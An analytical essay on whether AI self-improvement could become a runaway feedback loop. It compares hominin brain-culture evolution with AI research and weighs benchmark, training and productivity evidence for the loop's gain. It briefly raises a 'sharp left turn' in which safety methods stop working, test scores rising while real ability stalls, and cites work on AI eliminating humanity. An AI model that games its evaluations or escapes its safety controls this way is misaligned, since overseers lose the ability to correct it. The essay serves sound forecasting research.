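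If natural selection could produce intelligence without foresight, engineers should find it easier. Yudkowsky compares the problem to building a freely rotating wheel, which evolution has hardly ever achieved because half a wheel is useless, while an engineer can plan the whole thing. This is a good reason to think that human-level AI is possible, but not that it would take little computation. According to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, Shulman and Bostrom estimated that computers would need more than a century of progress at the pace of Moore's law to match all the computation in the evolution of intelligence. Engineers therefore have to take shortcuts, and we cannot tell from evolution how many there are above the human level.

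### The dispute over a "sharp left turn"

In 2022 Nate Soares, also of MIRI, predicted that AI systems might undergo a "sharp left turn", in which their abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the methods that kept them safe stop working. He compared this to human evolution, in which people's abilities extended far beyond the problems their ancestors faced, but their motives did not stay tied to reproduction, as contraception use shows.

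Quintin Pope objected in 2023 that this comparison leaves out how evolution stores learning. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he describes evolution as two processes, one inside the other. Each animal starts learning almost from scratch, takes billions of small learning steps in its lifetime, and dies. Evolution then takes a single step by slightly changing the mix of genes. Once culture let each generation build on what the last had learned, a vast amount of learning that had previously been lost began to accumulate.

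AI developers do not delete everything a model has learned whenever they make a small change to its design. Pope therefore thinks AI training already has the advantage that culture gave humans, and he sees no reason to expect the same jump again. If he is right, the rapid rise of human culture is poor evidence for a coming jump in AI, though other evidence could support one.

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit replied that part of Pope's argument was misleading about evolutionary history. Pope had written that everything animals learn is lost when they die, but chimpanzees have local traditions, so culture did not begin with humans. Something must have changed in how much culture our ancestors could pass on or build up, and unless we know what it was, we can't be sure that AI systems already have it.

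Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain learns, revisited the dispute in a 2025 review. He identified three ingredients of open-ended progress: producing new ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them. With these, people went from stone tools to modern science without being given the knowledge from outside. He thought the AI systems of the time only partly had this combination, and that a future system that fully had it could make a similar leap.

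Much of the disagreement is about what "culture" means. AI training already lets one generation of models learn from material that earlier people and models produced, which supports Pope's view. Byrnes describes something more demanding, a group of systems that keeps making discoveries and learning from them without people choosing what the systems learn. Human groups learn this way without outside direction, and a runaway process would need this part of culture.

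### The two loops part by part

Researchers also disagree about which part of AI development corresponds to evolution. Pope compares training a model with an animal's lifetime of learning. Byrnes argued in 2021 that human programmers would probably write the learning algorithm themselves, a job that evolution did by blind search. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) compares changes to code and hardware with genetic evolution, reusable data and tools with cultural evolution, and specialisation among AI systems with the human division of labour.

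The table compares the loop between hominin brains and culture with AI systems that help to do AI research.

| Part of the loop | Brains and culture | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | genes, by random mutation, and skills that people invent | code, designs and training data that people or AI systems propose |
| What selects | survival and reproduction, and learners' choice of whom to copy | test scores, customers and developers' judgement |
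| What is inherited | half of each parent's genes, and whatever learners manage to copy | code, data and trained models, which computers copy exactly |
| What it costs | food, dangerous births and a long childhood | chips, electricity and researchers' time |
| Length of a cycle | about 25 years for genes, much less for a skill | hours for a small change to code, often months for a new model |
| What stops it | energy, head size at birth and lost skills | compute, data, slow experiments and the difficulty of further discoveries |

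Human evolution and AI development differ most in how better thinking leads to better brains or models. Among hominins, intelligence could lead to better brains only if it helped them get food or defeat rivals and so raise more surviving children, who inherited slightly different brains by chance. An AI system that finds a better training method can help developers use it in the next model. Genewein and colleagues therefore suggest that changes to the basic design may play a much larger part in AI than genetic changes have played in people since *Homo sapiens* first appeared.

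People are still part of this path. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that even in systems that use simulated evolution, people define the possible designs, the allowed changes and the measure of success. This is a good argument that AI systems were not improving themselves on their own. It doesn't show that the gain is below one, because a feedback loop can include people, as the loop between brains and culture did.

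#### The length of a cycle

Whether a feedback loop runs away depends on its gain, but how fast it grows also depends on how long each cycle takes. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its neutron multiplication factor, k, was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes because some neutrons appeared only after a delay. With the same k and no delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, if each cycle raises ability by 10%, ability doubles in about 7.3 cycles. That takes about 182 years if a cycle lasts 25 years, but about seven months if it lasts one month.

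Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what this means for AI. Economists often describe the growth of an AI system's ability, A, as

dA/dt = kA^r

where k here only sets the speed. Growth is exponential when r is 1, and when r is above 1 the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that if each cycle takes a fixed time, ability cannot reach infinity by any date, however fast the improvements grow. If each cycle takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many cycles fit into twice the length of the first, and even equal improvements would then add up to infinity. He also finds a form of growth between these cases, faster than exponential but without such a date.

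No real system becomes infinitely capable, and Ord expects any such growth to end in a plateau. His result matters in practice because once developers cannot shorten the cycle any further, growth can stay rapid but can no longer follow the most explosive curve. Exponential growth would still be a runaway as defined here, since it sustains itself.

#### Old limits and new ones

Some limits on hominins have no equivalent in machines. A birth canal does not limit a model's size, and developers can spread it over thousands of chips. Energy is also a looser constraint, because a data centre can draw far more power than food supplies to a brain. Once one copy of a model has learned something, developers can transfer it to every other copy without the years of learning that each child needs.

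AI systems depend on chips and electricity as humans depend on food, and each new generation of models may need much more of both. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether improvements in software alone could sustain a runaway, and concludes that this would require AI systems to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. Ord describes a model of these two effects in which r = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers speed up discovery and β measures how quickly discoveries get harder. The most explosive growth requires λ to be larger than β. Neither number can be estimated from human evolution, because natural selection did not depend on researchers.

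Data could also run short. Children learn from the world around them, while AI developers have already used much of the existing human-written text. Models can generate more text, but Genewein and colleagues note that naively training a model on its own output over and over can make its performance level off or get worse. Self-play works better where a system can check its own results. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, much as rivalry between hominins kept raising the standard each had to beat.

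Experiments take time, even if the researcher is a fast AI system. Testing a new way to train a large model may require training one, and making better chips requires factories. AI systems might need fewer experiments if they choose better ones, but Genewein and colleagues expect physical work to slow any self-improvement.

Deciding which changes are improvements may be the least familiar of the new limits. Natural selection worked without a separate test of intelligence because it favored whatever left more surviving offspring. Developers rely on tests as proxies for what they want, and Genewein and colleagues say that no one has a quick, reliable way to measure general ability above the human level. Without one, a system's test scores could keep rising after its real ability had stopped improving.

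Human review adds a further delay if people check each new system before using it to help build the next. Developers or governments could also deliberately slow progress after an accident. Genewein and colleagues point out that economic and military competition would create pressure to speed up.

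## Measurements of reinforcement in artificial systems

AI developers can retrain a system with one ability improved and record how much each generation of models contributes to the next. Researchers can do neither with hominins. Training experiments can show whether abilities inside a model strengthen one another, while records of research work can show whether AI speeds up the development of better AI. These questions are separate because learning to program could leave a model no better at mathematics and still let it save its developers months of programming.

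### Correlated benchmark scores

Developers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Several researchers have applied Spearman's method to the scores, with models in place of people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 models and 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40–50% in people. Ilić and Gignac suspected that the benchmarks were too similar, which would inflate the figure, and declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence.

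Later studies found even stronger factors. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. He also compared models from different periods on four of these benchmarks.

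| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | Share of variation in one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| from September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that models began to specialise in late 2024, when developers trained some of them to work through problems at length before answering. But he had only four models from this period, too few to confirm the change.

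A common cause could produce all these correlations. Developers usually train newer models with more data and computing power, which raises most scores at once. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 between the logarithm of model size and the largest factor in Ryan Burnell and colleagues' 2023 study of 29 models. Krakauer adds that models learn from much the same internet text and that companies tune them for well-known benchmarks.

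The fall in correlations that Krakauer found could mean simply that the later models were closer to one another in training compute. Suppose a model's score on each test is the logarithm of its training compute plus an independent component with a standard deviation of 1, so that neither ability affects the other. The correlation between two tests is then 9/(9 + 1), or 0.90, among models whose log compute has a standard deviation of 3, and 0.43 among models whose log compute has a standard deviation of 0.87. These match the highest and lowest averages in Krakauer's table.

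Benchmark correlations resemble the correlations between abilities across primate species, with compute in the place of neuron number. Neither can reveal a loop.

### Training one ability and testing another

Researchers can test whether one ability improves another, or whether both merely share a cause, by training two copies of a model that differ in a single ingredient. They have often used this method to test whether training on computer code improves abilities other than programming. In 2024, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the company Cohere trained small models with and without code in their data. Adding code raised scores by up to 8.2% on reasoning in ordinary language and 4.2% on general knowledge. These are relative increases, so a gain of 8.2% would raise a score of 50 to about 54.

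In the same year, Jackson Petty, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Tal Linzen found that replacing more of the text with code made their models better at arithmetic and at tasks with highly structured answers, but worse at some tests of grammar and of knowledge about the world. The models may have done worse on these tests partly because, with a fixed amount of training, more code means less ordinary text.

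Training on mathematics also has mixed effects. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics had gained little in other fields. The researchers then trained one model on mathematics in two ways. The model often lost general abilities when it learned to imitate worked solutions, but its improvement carried over to other fields when it attempted the problems itself and received a reward for correct answers. How much training one ability improves another therefore depends partly on the method of training.

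In 2025, Yu Li and colleagues reported that training models on mathematics made them better at logic puzzles and vice versa, while training on code had mixed effects. This comes close to testing both a and b in the two-ability equations, but to calculate the gain, researchers would also need to put the two effects on a common scale.

Even when training on one subject raises scores in another, the first ability may not have strengthened the second. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a model's answers at random. Its score on a mathematics test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training probably drew out skills that the model already had. Puzzle training could raise mathematics scores in the same way.

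Work by Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues in 2025 fits this explanation. They trained models in six fields and found that mathematics, programming and science improved easily after training in other fields. Logic, simulation and reasoning about tables improved substantially only after training in the same field. The models' original training data contains much less material on these three subjects, so the models may have fewer existing skills for later training to draw out.

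All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and companies publish little about how they train their largest models. But the leading models' abilities are still uneven. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites company reports from 2026 in which models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but rarely solved complex debugging problems. Such large differences between related skills would be surprising if every ability strongly raised every other, but they are compatible with weak links, or with strong links between only some abilities.

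These experiments resemble Darwin's loop between speech and thought more than the other loops proposed for human evolution. But the effects occur while one model is learning, as in the mutualism model of childhood. A loop across generations of models would require improvement in mathematics to make further training in programming more worthwhile, and vice versa.

### How much of the research AI does

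In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous, and more than 90% was at the "leads" level or the one below, where AI can do large parts of a task under close direction.

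Anthropic calculated these figures from internal messages and documents, using its own models as raters. A model that overrates Claude's contribution would inflate the index. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give third-party evaluators access to data and systems comparable to that of its employees, which may eventually let outsiders check the index.

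The share of work that AI leads is also different from how much it speeds research up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If AI did 80% of the work ten times as fast, research would go about 3.6 times as fast, and the remaining fifth of the work would take up most of the time. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into it when human code review became the constraint. The calculation leaves out the benefit of experiments that researchers would have skipped without AI.

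Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5 is consistent with AI doing a large share of the work but producing a smaller speed-up. In the model's system card, a safety report from July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers" and did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. This too is a company's judgement of its own product, and it may not apply to later models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, has topped an independent ranking.

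Cunningham and colleagues collected several other measures of AI's contribution to technical work.

| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of Anthropic's technical staff with Claude | about 4 times as high | the staff's own estimates |
| Productivity of technical workers with AI | 1.4 to 2 times as high | the workers' own estimates, in a survey by the research group METR |
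| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | about 8 times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| How often Claude beat human researchers at choosing what to do next | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used for AI coding | 100 times as high after six months | OpenAI |

People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity. Counts of code can also mislead, because eight times as much code may contain far less than eight times as much useful research.

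### Whether the research loop sustains itself

None of these measures is the gain. To estimate it, we need to know how much an improvement in AI comes back in the next generation of models. Cunningham and colleagues follow an improvement through three links:

1. More capable AI increases research effort, which combines the work of people, AI systems and experiments.
2. More research effort improves algorithms, so that a model of a given ability needs less compute to train.
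3. Better algorithms make the next models more capable.

Each link is measured as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If the product of the three elasticities is more than one, which is the same condition as a gain above one, progress would speed up even if developers added no people or chips.

They set the link from research to algorithms at one, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure the link from algorithms to capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A model gains about 6.5 points each time its training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. Doubling algorithmic efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points.

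The remaining link, from capability to research effort, is the least certain. An extra point on the index must increase research effort by about 15% (1/6.5) to produce another point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI. If the staff's estimate of a fourfold increase in productivity is right and the increase was spread evenly over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%.

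On these figures, a one-point increase leads through feedback to a further increase of about 0.56 points, which is the gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger.

With a gain below one, abilities in the two-ability equations settle at a fixed level. Algorithms in this model would instead keep improving with a constant number of people and chips, but by a smaller percentage each year. If those inputs kept growing, a gain of 0.56 would eventually multiply the effect of faster growth in them by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3.

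The estimate changes considerably with the assumptions. The table applies the same formula to different figures.

| Assumption | Gain |
|---|---|
| Productivity rose 1.4 times over the 16 points | 0.14 |
| Productivity doubled over the 16 points | 0.28 |
| Productivity rose fourfold over the 16 points | 0.56 |
| Productivity rose fourfold, all of it in the last 8 points | 1.1 |
| Productivity rose fourfold over the 16 points, and algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.2 |

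The tenfold figure is the highest published estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and the lowest is 1.5-fold. They consider a fourfold increase in productivity very likely too high, and they point out that total research effort rises by less than people's productivity does, because labour is only part of research. However, the latest AI improvements have probably added more to research than earlier ones did. The evidence favours a gain below one over the whole period, but it does not rule out a higher gain now.

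A gain above one could also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, which end when progress depends on something AI has not improved. The gain also rose and then fell in the simulations of brains and culture.

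Improvement could also be confined to a narrow set of abilities. Computers can easily check whether a program runs faster, so AI may improve quickly at making algorithms more efficient without improving as much at work that is harder to check. Similarly, hominins could have become better at outwitting one another without making better tools.

Other authors emphasise that some gains in AI ability may not feed back into research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI can get better at general tasks without getting better at the activities that limit the pace of research. The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) allows only part of the potential gain to survive development, and includes a delay before an improvement helps with further research.

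The research loop most resembles the one between brains and culture, with algorithms in place of the stock of skills. The estimate of 0.56 leaves out a slower loop through money, in which better AI brings in revenue that buys more chips, much as better hunting may have fed bigger brains. Including this loop would raise the total feedback.

### Whether progress has sped up

If the research loop were a runaway process, AI capabilities should eventually improve at an increasing rate. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, faster than before. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

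More compute and better algorithms, the familiar causes of progress, could account for this pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which would add 9 to 10 points to the index. A threefold yearly improvement in algorithms would add another 7. Together these make about 16 to 18 points, slightly more than the actual increase, so a new feedback loop isn't needed to explain it. But these figures come mostly from before AI agents did much research, and little is known about how much compute was used to train recent models. If growth in compute has slowed, faster progress in algorithms could have made up for it.

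*Over eight months of progress in two* argues that Claude Mythos Preview represented more than half a year of normal progress in two months, and might mark the start of a faster trend. A single model is weak evidence of a trend, as Todd points out about a recent jump on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself. Todd suggests that an unusually large increase in training compute may have caused that jump.

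The writer Ramez Naam reached the opposite conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), where he interpreted the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Such tasks are closer than general benchmarks to the work that must improve for the loop to speed up. But two or three years without visible acceleration would not prove that the gain is below one, because loops with gains above and below one can look alike at first.

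Better data would help more than a longer series of benchmark scores. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that the evidence comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital rather than labour. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes a shared list of research tasks to make companies easier to compare.

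Cunningham and colleagues also want a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model raises productivity. A company could give similar research teams models that are five index points apart. By their figures, the team with the better model would have to do about twice as much research as the other for the gain to exceed one.
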